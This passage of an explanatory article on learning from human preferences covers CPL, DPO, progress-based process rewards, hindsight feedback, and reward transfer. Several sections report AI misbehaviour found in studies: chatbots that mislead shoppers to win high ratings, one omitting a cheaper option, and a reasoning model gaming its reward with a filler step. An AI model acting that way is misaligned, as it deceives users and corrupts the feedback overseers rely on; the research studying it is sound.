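$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\sum_{(h,h')\in D} \log \sigma\left(\alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a'_t \mid s'_t)\right)$$

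where $h$ is the clip the person chose. Minimising this loss is ordinary supervised learning. It makes the actions in chosen clips more likely relative to those in rejected clips, and the program never fits a reward or a value function or runs reinforcement learning.

Alice picks vegetables 92% of the time, so with $\alpha = 1$, CPL fits a policy that serves vegetables with probability 0.92 and ice cream with probability 0.08. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.1 and −2.5, which differ by 2.4, as before. CPL learns the same policy whether Alice eats vegetables for her health or for the taste, and the policy suits her in either case as long as the menu stays the same.

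The policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so CPL can't add an arbitrary constant to every advantage, the error that kept agents from finishing. Hejna and colleagues also prove that the learned policy is optimal for some reward function, whatever the data. If people judge by regret with logistic noise, then with unlimited comparisons that function has the same optimal policy as their own reward.

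When data is limited, very different policies can fit it equally well. In one example, people compare only two of three available actions and prefer each half the time. A policy that splits its choices evenly between these two fits the data perfectly, but so does one that takes each of them 10% of the time and the untested third action 80% of the time. Multiplying the rejected clip's score by a factor between 0 and 1 addresses this by penalising policies that rarely take the actions in the data. With a factor of 0.5, the loss per comparison rises from 0.69 for both policies to about 0.88 for the first and 1.43 for the second.

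Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer and picking items from a bin. They compared it mainly with P-IQL, which fits a reward under the partial-return model and then trains a policy on it. When both methods received the robot's state directly and had one comparison for every two clips, CPL succeeded more often in five of the six tasks. When they learned from images, the two were about equal on most tasks, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and had less than a quarter as many parameters.

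A program generated these comparisons using the advantages of an expert policy, so they were guaranteed to follow the choice model. The researchers also used human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 or 500 comparisons per dataset. The table gives performance scores, where higher is better. The Preference Transformer is another method that fits a reward first.

| Robot and data | Human comparisons | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
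|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL is clearly best in one row of the table and clearly worst in another. Because there were so few comparisons, it also needed a separate model that learned to predict the person's choices between whole clips and then labelled many more pairs. Hejna and colleagues suspect that CPL did poorly on Walker because a single person labelled that data using rules planned in advance, which may not follow regret. If so, the table provides little evidence about how ordinary raters judge. Researchers still use the regret model, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) presents CPL as a way to address both unrealistic choice models and the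 difficulty of reinforcement learning.

CPL assumes that people know which actions are best and that the developer knows how heavily people discount the future. False beliefs are a serious problem for CPL because it has no separate value function to account for them. For example, the person who thinks the grid wraps around teaches a CPL policy to head left.

### Reading a chatbot's probabilities as action values

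Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Hejna and colleagues show that it is the special case of CPL in which both clips start in the same state and each contains a single action, the complete reply. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive DPO again in *From r to Q*, this time treating each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action.

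The state is now the prompt and the tokens so far, and an action adds one more token, so nothing is left to chance. For the best policy under the usual penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V_*(s') - V_*(s)$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage, which is the reward shaped by the value function. The advantage is about 0.7 times $\beta$ if training doubles the token's probability, for example from 10% to 20%, and about −0.7 times $\beta$ if training halves it.

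Over a complete reply, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so its value cancels too, and the result is the usual DPO loss. DPO therefore fits an advantage for every token, although people compare only complete replies. The raw scores from which a language model computes its next-token probabilities then serve as action values.

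Advantages avoid the earlier problem of dividing a score among the parts of a conversation. Suppose one explanation gives a good solution 5 points for its final answer, and another gives 3 points for the key equation and 2 for the answer. If the explanations agree on the total for every complete reply, they assign the same advantage to every token. In the second explanation, writing the equation earns 3 points immediately but leaves 3 fewer to earn later. Comparisons of complete replies therefore determine the advantages but not the rewards, at least if there are enough comparisons to cover the possible continuations.

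The derivation assumes that people judge a reply by its total reward, which is the partial-return model. For complete replies to the same prompt, the regret model predicts the same choices, so DPO is compatible with either. If a rater prefers a reply because of what they expect it to lead to next week, DPO divides the value of that expected outcome among the tokens like any other reward.

We shouldn't read too much into the word "values" here, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model's probabilities are optimal for some reward function, even if the model has never been trained on human comparisons. This means we can describe a model's behaviour as pursuing a reward, but how close that reward is to what people want depends on the training data.

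The evidence that DPO assigns credit to the right tokens is suggestive at best. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They then introduced two errors into a summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary to 250,000 and the position to a management role. The token scores changed mainly at those two errors. They describe this as a qualitative observation that needs a larger study.

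They also used the model's own probabilities to guide a search that keeps several partial summaries and extends the most promising ones. With five partial summaries, the share of results that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summary rose by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became far too long and their quality fell, as we would expect if the search were exploiting errors in a learned reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines why scores based on a model's own probabilities make poor reward models.

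The advantage reading explains why DPO often makes even the preferred replies less likely, although it widens the gap between them and the rejected ones. Once training has changed the model, the logarithm of the ratio of a token's new probability to its original one is always negative on average over the tokens the starting model would choose. Developers commonly train the starting model on the preferred replies, so those replies lose probability.

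### Rewarding progress towards a correct answer

In mathematics the final goal is easy to check, so researchers can measure how useful a step is instead of inferring it from people's choices. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score a finished solution, from process reward models, which score each step. Developers usually train process reward models to classify steps as correct or incorrect.

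Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's score should measure how much the step helps. A model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to find its way to an answer. They score a step by the change in the chance of eventual success:

$$A(s_h,a_h) = Q(s_h,a_h) - Q(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

Here $Q$ is the probability of reaching the correct answer after a step. A program estimates it by finishing the solution many times from that point and counting the successes. Steps before the answer have no reward of their own, so this advantage is purely instrumental.

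Earlier automated methods scored steps by $Q$, which mixes the quality of a step with the quality of the position before it. Suppose one partial solution has a 60% chance of success and its next step reduces this to 55%, while another has a 30% chance and its next step raises it to 50%. A search that keeps only one will choose the first, even though its last step made success less likely. Setlur and colleagues combine $Q$ with a measure of the step's own contribution, so the search considers both promising positions and helpful steps.

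How much progress a step makes depends on which model will finish the solution, and Setlur and colleagues measure it with a separate model, which they call the prover. Using the advantages of the model being trained would add nothing, because reinforcement learning already computes them from the final result. A very weak prover fails whatever steps came before, and a very strong one succeeds regardless, so neither can be used to tell good steps from bad ones.

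Giving a model $K$ attempts makes it a stronger prover by raising its chance of success from $Q$ to $1-(1-Q)^K$. If a step raises the chance of success with one attempt from 10% to 20%, it raises the chance with four attempts from 34% to 59%, which is a much clearer signal. With 32 attempts, the chance rises only from 97% to nearly 100%, so the step looks almost worthless. In a search experiment with the smallest model, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

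The researchers tested the method on mathematics problems with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Using progress to guide a search improved accuracy by more than 8% over generating complete solutions and picking the one an outcome reward model scored highest. It also needed between a fifth and two-thirds of the computation. In reinforcement learning with the two smaller models, adding progress to the outcome reward improved accuracy by more than 6% and needed between a sixth and a fifth of the data. Earlier process reward models had improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2% in this setting. The weaker 2-billion model was the best prover for training the 9-billion one.

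Training failed when the reward included a strong prover's $Q$ instead of its progress score. The model learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This step got a high score because the prover could solve most problems after it. The prover could have solved them equally well before, so the step's progress score is about 0. The model's own solutions were often wrong. For example, it calculated that a club of 25 members can choose a committee of four in 104,005 ways, when the correct number is 12,650.

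This resembles the agent that stops at the instrumental goal, since both collect reward for a good position without going on to use it, but the causes differ. In the three-state example, stopping is the best policy for the fitted reward. According to Setlur and colleagues, the reasoning model could have earned more reward by solving the problem, and would have learned to if training had compared every possible step at each point. Training compared only a sample of steps, so the model learned to collect the easy reward instead.

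The prover also limits the method, because Setlur and colleagues kept it fixed during training and don't know how to choose a good one automatically as the trained model improves. A model that predicts progress also makes errors. Their 2024 results are for fairly small models. By April 2025, according to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, many researchers had turned to verifiers that give a written explanation of their judgements as well as a score.

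### The cost of leaving out the goal

Setlur and colleagues always have access to the correct answers, so they can recalculate their progress scores if the scores become outdated. A developer who has learned only advantages from people's choices can't do this, because the learned function doesn't represent what the actions were for.

Suppose someone invents an ice cream as healthy as vegetables. An assistant that has learned Alice's rewards and what she expects from her dinners can calculate that the new dessert is worth 2 + 7.2 = 9.2 to her, compared with 6.2 for vegetables, and suggest it before she has chosen it. A CPL assistant has learned only that she chooses vegetables 92% of the time and ordinary ice cream 8% of the time. It can't determine from those percentages whether she would love the new dessert or simply prefers vegetables, so it would have to collect new choices in either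 case.

Planning again with the old advantages as the reward doesn't solve this. If a wall appears between the agent and its goal, the fitted score for walking towards the goal is still 0, while the first step of a detour still scores −2. An agent that maximises these scores will push against the wall forever. The true reward subtracts 1 point for every step, so an agent that had learned it would take the detour.

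## Asking people different questions

The simplest way to find out what Alice would think of a dessert as healthy as vegetables is to ask her. Fitting a new formula to the same dinners can only divide one number between taste and health differently, but asking about a meal that breaks the usual link between the two gives the program new data to fit.

### The counterfactual test

We can find out why someone wants something by asking whether they would still want it without its usual effects. For example, we could ask Alice whether she would still choose vegetables if they did nothing for her health. Any part of her preference that disappears was instrumental.

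This requires dinners in which taste and health vary independently. Suppose a cook can make ice cream that is as healthy as vegetables, and vegetables that taste the same as usual but are no healthier than ice cream. With the numbers used so far, the taste of ice cream is worth 3 more to Alice than the taste of vegetables, and the better chance of feeling well the next day is worth 5.4. The last column shows the other Alice, who doesn't care about her health and simply likes vegetables more, by 2.4.

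| Choice | Lead of the first option for the Alice who eats for health | How often she picks it | How often the Alice who likes vegetables picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables or ice cream, as they normally are | −3 + 5.4 = 2.4 | 92% | 92% |
| Vegetables or ice cream, equally healthy | −3 | 5% | 92% |
| Healthy ice cream or ordinary ice cream | 5.4 | 99.5% | 50% |
| Unhealthy vegetables or healthy ice cream | −3 − 5.4 = −8.4 | 0.02% | 92% |

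The two women give the same answer about ordinary dinners and very different answers about the rest. When the dinners are equally healthy, only taste differs, so the lead of −3 is the weight of taste. When both options are ice cream, only health differs, so the lead of 5.4 is the weight of health. The other two choices test whether the weights add up, which they wouldn't if, for example, Alice enjoyed ice cream less when she knew it was good for her.

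Some of these percentages are too extreme to measure. Alice would pick the less healthy ice cream only about once in 220 choices. A better option is to offer her a dessert that raises her chance of a good day from 20% to 40%. She would pick it over ordinary ice cream 86% of the time, which gives a lead of 1.8. The full health effect is three times as large.

The test also shows why Alice wants vegetables, which a fitted value function doesn't, but someone first has to guess the reason. If she eats them to impress her doctor, and the question removes the health benefit but leaves the doctor impressed, she will still prefer vegetables and her preference will look terminal. Passing the test shows only that a preference doesn't depend on the consequences that the question removed.

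We can ask the same question about an agent's behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, we could ask people whether they would still prefer the agent to be at the top of the ladder if the key were gone. Researchers have tried several ways of changing what raters know or what they are asked, and some of these methods come close to this test.

### Judging after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show the rater what a piece of advice led to before asking for a judgement. They are concerned that a chatbot can manipulate the rater's forecast of how its advice will turn out, so training on immediate judgements rewards it for raising false hopes. They want to replace the rater's forecast with an outcome, not to learn instrumental preferences as such.

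Their main test is set in an online shop. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot knows the features of the three models on sale. The customer asks questions, then buys one or leaves. With hindsight feedback, the customer judges the service after learning whether the purchase meets the requirement. The researchers also calculate a true utility, which is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,860 when a suitable model was available for $1,438 scores 0.77.

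A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and made the 10,000 training comparisons for each task, so no people took part in the training. A small chatbot (Llama-2-7B) trained by reinforcement learning on immediate feedback earned an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true utility was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the rating was 0.41, but the true utility rose to 0.18.

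Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B, in ten scenarios. Half used a version trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on hindsight feedback.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
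| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from whether buyers kept the item | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they knew what they had bought. The drop of 1.1 points in the first column roughly shows how much a rating can depend on a forecast, at least for shopping advice from a chatbot whose training had rewarded misleading claims. It is unclear whether people's own hindsight judgements would train a chatbot equally well. In a separate check, the language model's preference matched that of the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

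Hindsight feedback alone isolates neither kind of preference. It removes the rater's forecast, but the score still combines the value of the reply itself with the value of its consequences. The same set-up could separate the two, because whoever runs the simulation also chooses the outcomes. The earlier rater, for example, values a working program at 10 and pleasant writing at 1. If we show this rater the same reply twice, once with a program that works and once with a program that fails, the difference of 10 in the scores is purely instrumental. If we show a pleasant reply and a plain one, and both programs work, the difference of 1 is terminal, and the rater picks the pleasant reply 73% of the time. Liang and colleagues didn't try this, but it would adapt the counterfactual test to chatbots.

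Presenting outcomes takes time. The median participant needed 4 minutes 54 seconds for one scenario, including a short written explanation, while a pair of clips in the 2017 experiments took a few seconds. Using a language model as the rater saves people's time, but generating one full set of comparisons took more than two days of computing.

### Teaching raters what to judge

Another option is to keep the standard formula and get people to answer as it assumes, by judging only the rewards inside each clip. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with some participants and tried to get others to judge by regret. In one experiment they showed each clip's reward or regret beside it, which is possible only when the true reward is known. In other experiments they taught people a rule for judging clips or just reworded the question.

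| Method | People per group | Effect when steering towards partial return | Effect when steering towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, same game | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Reworded question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

People learned to calculate either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", practised on 12 pairs with feedback, and then compared 50 pairs on their own. When the test moved from the delivery van to the spaceship, only those who had learned to calculate the score so far kept applying their rule. The other group, trained on regret, found it harder to concentrate (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and felt less able to work out the required number. Fatigue is a plausible explanation,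 but untrained people's answers already fitted regret fairly well in this game, so training also had less room to improve the fit.

The reworded questions were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers also considered "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?", but it lost in a vote. It is closer to the counterfactual test than the question they chose because it explicitly excludes everything that comes later, so it seems worth trying.

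Small changes in wording can have unexpected effects. In the version of the game with tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make people consider the rewards and where the van ended up. But the only significant effect was to move people's answers towards judging the decisions.

Steering people to answer according to a preference model usually improved the reward function learned with that model. The exception was training people to judge by partial return in the van game, which made the learned driving worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to comparisons of partial returns not fully determining the reward function. So answers that express terminal preferences more purely don't guarantee a better reward function.

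We can measure instrumental preferences by asking people about decisions, which reflect both terminal and instrumental preferences, and subtracting their answers about immediate outcomes, which reflect only terminal ones. If we asked Alice which dinner she would enjoy more, ignoring tomorrow, she would choose vegetables 5% of the time, which gives vegetables a lead of −3. If we asked which dinner is the better decision, she would choose them 92% of the time, a lead of 2.4. The difference of 5.4 is the value of the health effect. This assumes that she answers both questions equally carefully, because careless answers move the percentages towards 50% and the lead towards 0.

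Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly propose collecting separate datasets under different choice models, so that each dataset supplies information the others lack, but they haven't tested combining them.

Training roughly doubled the time each person needed, from about 15 minutes to 30, judging by payments set at $15 an hour. Rewording the question adds no time, but asking two questions about each pair doubles the number of answers people have to give.

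Judging only immediate outcomes is harder outside a game. Someone rating a chatbot's code may have almost nothing to judge if they ignore everything that happens after they read it. Terminal preferences measured this way would be accurate but of little use without a separate question about what the code is for.

### Asking for reasons

People can also explain their choices. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add a short reason, such as "the cube is larger", to each comparison. They want to stop reward models from rewarding features that just happen to accompany what people want.

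A neural network represents each clip as a vector $\phi$, and a fixed language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$ of the same length. The method then splits the clip's vector into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

Both parts contribute to the clip's fitted reward. Training makes the part along the reason account for the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference between the two clips in the rest of the reward. If the reason mentions size, rewarding colour therefore does little to reduce the training loss.

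The researchers tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. They then swapped the colours. A reward model trained on both tasks without reasons chose correctly in 60% of the picking pairs and 82% of the placing pairs. With reasons, the stricter version reached 82% and 94%. When only a quarter of the training pairs had reasons, it still got 78% of the picking pairs right. Reasons didn't always help, since accuracy on a pulling task fell from 91% to 86% when the model learned four tasks together.

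A program supplied all the preferences and reasons, and in the cube tasks the stated reason was always the true one. These results therefore show how useful reliable reasons would be. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. Without human raters, they couldn't measure how much extra time giving reasons would take, but the result with a quarter of the reasons suggests that raters wouldn't have to explain every choice.

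The method as tested doesn't separate terminal from instrumental preferences. In the paper's opening example, a robot has to pick up a box large enough to store toys. The reason "it picks up the large box" correctly rules out colour, but people want a large box only so that the toys will fit, so the reward model would learn to reward a means. "Because the toys will fit" would state the purpose, but the learner would also have to record that size matters only for that purpose.

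Even so, asking people for their reasons has an advantage over the other methods. Someone designing a counterfactual question has to guess why Alice eats vegetables, but Alice can say that she eats them for her health, or to impress her doctor. The designer would then know which consequence to remove in the next question.

### Changing the environment

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses the environment in which people make their comparisons. In one task, a delivery robot learns which routes a person prefers, and the program can change the terrain, for instance from grass to gravel. If the short route always crosses grass, the person's choices can't show whether they like grass or want a quick delivery. The program can separate these explanations by putting the grass on a longer route instead.

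The program models the reward as a weighted sum of features such as path length and terrain, and it maintains a range of plausible weights. For each candidate environment, it samples several sets of weights, finds the best route under each, and picks the pair of routes whose comparison should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. It then searches for the environment with the most informative pair. Tung and colleagues report more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods, and lower mental workload for the people in their user study.

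The method is designed to learn rewards efficiently, and it still uses partial return as its choice model. Changing the terrain therefore helps isolate terminal preferences only if people judge just the routes shown. To measure instrumental preferences, we would have to change what happens after a clip ends. We could close the road ahead of the van and ask whether people still like where it stopped. The person who wanted a robot to head left did so because they thought the grid wrapped around. We could also tell them it doesn't and ask them to compare the same clips again, and if their preference reversed, we would know it was instrumental.

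Asking fewer questions saves raters time, but they have to understand each new environment before they can answer. The method also requires more computation. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), training a policy for every sampled set of weights can be slow.

### When the answers mislead

Counterfactual questions work only if people accept the premise. Suppose we tell Alice that tonight's vegetables are no healthier than ice cream, but she still expects half the usual benefit. The health effect is then worth 2.7 to her, the lead of vegetables is −0.3, and she picks them 43% of the time. We would conclude that she likes the two tastes almost equally, when she much prefers the taste of ice cream. Letting people experience the changed consequence would be more convincing than describing it, but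 it takes longer and is sometimes unsafe.

Simulating outcomes introduces the simulator's errors. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors do limited harm, because the simulator doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the prediction. True utility was 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, and 0.18 when the large model did. However, the simulator in this shop only had to check whether a purchase had the required feature. For medical or financial advice, it would have to predict what happens to people. If it consistently overrated some treatment, training would reward the chatbot for steering patients towards that treatment, even though the chatbot had no influence on the simulator.

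A rater can see the correct outcome and still lack information they need. In a case that Liang and colleagues present as a failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended one for $950 and didn't mention another suitable model for $770. The customer would learn that the dishwasher had adjustable racks and have no reason to complain. A rater who saw the full list would have noticed the overpayment. The researchers' "oracle" version of hindsight feedback provides this information.

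Stated reasons may be rationalisations. Alice might say that she eats vegetables for her health because it sounds better than admitting to habit. If her choices show that she still picks vegetables 92% of the time when she believes they have no health benefit, health was not the reason. Testing a stated reason in the next comparison is therefore safer than building it directly into the reward. Alice may also make hypothetical choices as the person she would like to be, so some of the test dinners should be real.

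Some consequences arrive too late for any rater to see. Liang and colleagues prove that if a simulation stops after $N$ steps, the error in comparing two options is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and 50 steps, this bound is about 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 60, out of a maximum total reward of 100, so the guarantee is nearly useless for people who care about the distant future. If Alice eats vegetables to protect her heart at seventy, nobody can wait for the outcome before asking her to compare two dinners. A hypothetical question can still show how much she wants a healthy heart, but the assistant needs medical evidence to find out whether vegetables will help.

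## When learned instrumental preferences stay valid

People want dollars because dollars buy things. If the currency collapsed, most people would soon stop wanting them. But an AI system that had learned from a woman's choices last year that she wanted dollars might still sell her other possessions to get more. By default, it couldn't tell that her preference had lapsed, because a record of her choices doesn't include why she wanted the dollars.

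Here, an instrumental preference is valid if acting on it still serves the person's terminal preferences. People can keep a preference after it stops being valid. For example, if a currency collapses while someone is asleep, they may still want to be paid in it until they hear the news. Asking people again is therefore not always enough to find out whether a preference is still valid.

### What an instrumental preference depends on

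Alice's lead of 2.4 for vegetables is the expected health benefit minus the better taste of ice cream:

$$\text{lead of vegetables} = 0.9 \times (0.8 - 0.2) \times 10 - 3 = 2.4$$

Each row of the table changes one thing and leaves the rest as it was.

| What the preference depends on | In the example | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | Vegetables raise the chance of a good day by 60 percentage points | The real effect drops below 33 points |
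| Her beliefs | She believes in the 60-point effect | She comes to believe that it is below 33 points |
| Her options | The alternative is ordinary ice cream | A shop starts selling ice cream as healthy as vegetables |
| What she does afterwards | She spends a good day in a way that is worth 10 | She spends it in a way that is worth less than 5.6 |
| The time horizon | Her discount factor is 0.9 | It drops below 0.5 |
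| Her terminal preferences | The taste of ice cream is worth 3 more | It is worth more than 5.4 more |

The environment and Alice's beliefs about it can change separately. If vegetables stop being good for her and she doesn't hear about it, she will still choose them 92% of the time, and an assistant that learns from her choices will keep serving them. If she reads a false article and gives up vegetables when they are as good for her as before, an assistant that copies every change in her choices will copy this mistake.

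The fourth row is easy to overlook. A chess grandmaster may prefer to sacrifice a rook because she sees a checkmate six moves later. A beginner who copies this preference but can't find the six moves loses the rook without gaining anything. The opposite can happen when an AI system takes over a task from people. They may prefer a slow, cautious route because they can't manage the fast one, and this reason no longer applies if the system can.

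A preference for a means is also less likely to stay valid the more causal links separate the means from its end. If each link independently has a 90% chance of holding for a year, a means three links away has a 73% chance of staying useful. For example, Alice's wish to be healthy depends on fewer links than her wish for vegetables. Similarly, a system that had learned "she wants whatever the shops accept" would switch currencies without new choices from her. But the system would need its own knowledge of what shops accept or what keeps people healthy, and people find it harder to judge a short clip by its effect on such a distant end.

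### When the means stop working

The three-state example of Marklund and colleagues shows what outdated preferences can cost. The agent waits in the common state for 15 steps on average, pays 1 point at the instrumental goal, and then collects 20 at the terminal goal. Suppose the last link breaks, so that moving on from the instrumental goal leads back to the common state. The 20 points are now out of reach, and the trip is pure cost. (This variation and its figures are not from the paper.)

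| What the agent relies on | What it does | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| The old advantages | Keeps making the trip | −1/16 |
| The true reward, the new transitions and the old values | Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 |
| The true reward, the new transitions and recalculated values | Stays in the common state | 0 |

An agent with the old advantages still scores moving at 0 and staying below 0, so it moves. It loses 1 point on each 16-step lap. This loss is small only because the penalty for the trip is small. If the penalty were 10 points, the trip would still have been worth making before the link broke, and the agent would now lose 10/16 of a point per step.

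The agent in the second row has more information but does far worse. It looks one step ahead using the new transitions, but evaluates the resulting states with the old values. At the instrumental goal, moving leads to a state with an old value of 0, while staying keeps it in a state with an old value of 16.8. It therefore stays and loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result. Updating the facts about the world without updating the values that depended on them can be worse than updating neither.

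However, the old values also make the change easy to detect. Before the link broke, an agent that left the instrumental goal got exactly what its values predicted. Afterwards, it reaches the common state instead of the terminal goal, and the result is 18.9 points below the prediction. Reinforcement learning algorithms routinely calculate this difference, called the temporal-difference error, to correct their value estimates. A system that keeps both a reward function and a value function could use it to detect, without asking anyone, that an instrumental preference may no longer be valid. A system with only advantages has no predicted reward or destination to compare with what happened.

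This check works only after the agent has tried the means and seen the result. The agent would discover at the first shop that its dollars are worthless, but it would take decades to discover that vegetables don't protect Alice's heart.

### How much change a preference can survive

We would like to know in advance which changes are small enough to ignore. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that for every state and action, at most a share $\delta$ of the probability moves to different next states. (This share is the total variation distance between the old and new transitions.) A standard result called the simulation lemma says that the value of any fixed policy then changes by at most

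$$\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a 1% change, this bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 for a discount factor of 0.9. For a discount factor of 0.99, it is 99 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees almost nothing.

The second figure is too pessimistic, as Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Imagine running the same policy in the old and the new environment side by side. At each step, the two runs can stay together with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, so after $t$ steps they are still together with a probability of at least $(1-\delta)^t$. In the worst case, the old run earns 1 per step after they separate and the new run earns 0. The total difference is then at most

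$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[1-(1-\delta)^t\big] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

The standard bound uses $t\delta$ in place of the bracket, so with a 1% change it gives a 200% chance of separation by step 200. The corrected bound can't be improved, because in some environments the difference equals the bound.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Standard bound at $\delta$ = 0.01 | Tight bound | Limit on what the old best policy can lose |
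|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |

The last column is twice the tight bound because the old best policy may do worse in the new environment than it did before, while some other policy does better. By the same reasoning, a single instrumental preference stays valid after the change if the preferred action's value exceeded the other's by more than twice the bound. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 1% change, a lead of 1.7 is enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lead would have to be almost as large as the whole range of possible values.

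So the guarantee is useful only when $\delta$ is much smaller than $1-\gamma$. Roughly, this means the expected number of altered outcomes within the agent's effective horizon must be far less than one.

In the worst case, long-term instrumental preferences are much more sensitive to small changes in the environment than to small changes in terminal preferences. If no reward changes by more than 0.01 and the transitions stay the same, a policy's value changes by at most 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 out of 100 for a discount factor γ of 0.99. A change of the same size in the transitions can lower the value by 49.7.

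Lobel and Parr's worst case involves an irreversible loss. Before the change, an agent stays in one state and earns 1 point per step. After the change, it has a 1% chance per step of moving permanently to a state where it earns nothing, so it loses 49.7 of its 100 points. If it had a 50% chance per step of returning, it would lose only 1.9 points.

The guarantee can also miss preferences that are very robust. Suppose the last link in the three-state example works only with probability $p$ and otherwise returns the agent to the common state. Making the trip then earns an average of $(20p-1)/(16+p)$ per step, which is positive whenever $p$ is above 5%. The preference for making the trip therefore stays valid even if the link fails 94% of the time, although the bound guarantees nothing for a change this large. The bound has to hold for every environment with a given $\delta$, including the worst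 one, so someone who knows which link has changed can usually get a tighter result by recalculating.

### Using a learned reward in a new environment

When the environment changes so much that the old instrumental preferences no longer hold, the system has to work out new ones from the learned reward. It can do this only if that reward doesn't have parts of the old environment built into it.

Potential-based shaping is harmless in every environment if the program computes it from the state the agent reaches. But a fitted reward often assigns one number to each state and action, which can include the potential of the state that used to follow. In the three-state example, using the value function as the potential gave a reward of 1.1 for moving on from the instrumental goal. After the link breaks, the agent still gets 1.1 for this move, and also for trying to leave the common state, so it keeps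 making the useless trip. If the program had used the actual next state, the agent would lose 17.8 points for the move, which would cancel the 16.8 for reaching the instrumental goal and leave the true penalty of 1.

Most results on this problem come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations rather than from comparisons. The aim is to recover only the terminal part of the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) calls a learned reward transferable if its optimal policy in a new environment is also nearly optimal for the expert's true reward.

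Demonstrations in a single environment determine a reward on states and actions only up to potential-based shaping. A second environment helps because the potential would have to fit both sets of transitions. If the two environments differ enough, only a constant fits both, and a constant doesn't change which policies are optimal when episodes never end. Earlier work gave a yes-or-no test for whether the environments differ enough, but it assumes that we know the experts' policies exactly.

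Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the test can fail badly with approximate knowledge. In their example, one of two states is rewarding, and the expert's actions have no influence on the next state in one environment and almost none in the other. These two environments pass the test, but the expert's behaviour in them reveals very little about the reward. A learner could infer the exact opposite of the true reward, and both demonstrations would still look nearly optimal under it. A policy based on that reward performs poorly in a third environment, where an action can take the agent out of the good state.

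They therefore use a continuous measure of how different the environments are. They prove that a reward learned from imperfect data transfers to any environment with the same states and actions if the demonstrations come from at least two sufficiently different environments, and to small changes in the original environment if they come from just one. As with comparisons, another remedy is to let the reward depend only on the state, which Amin and colleagues explored in 2017. That works only if people's terminal preferences are about states and not about how the agent reaches them.

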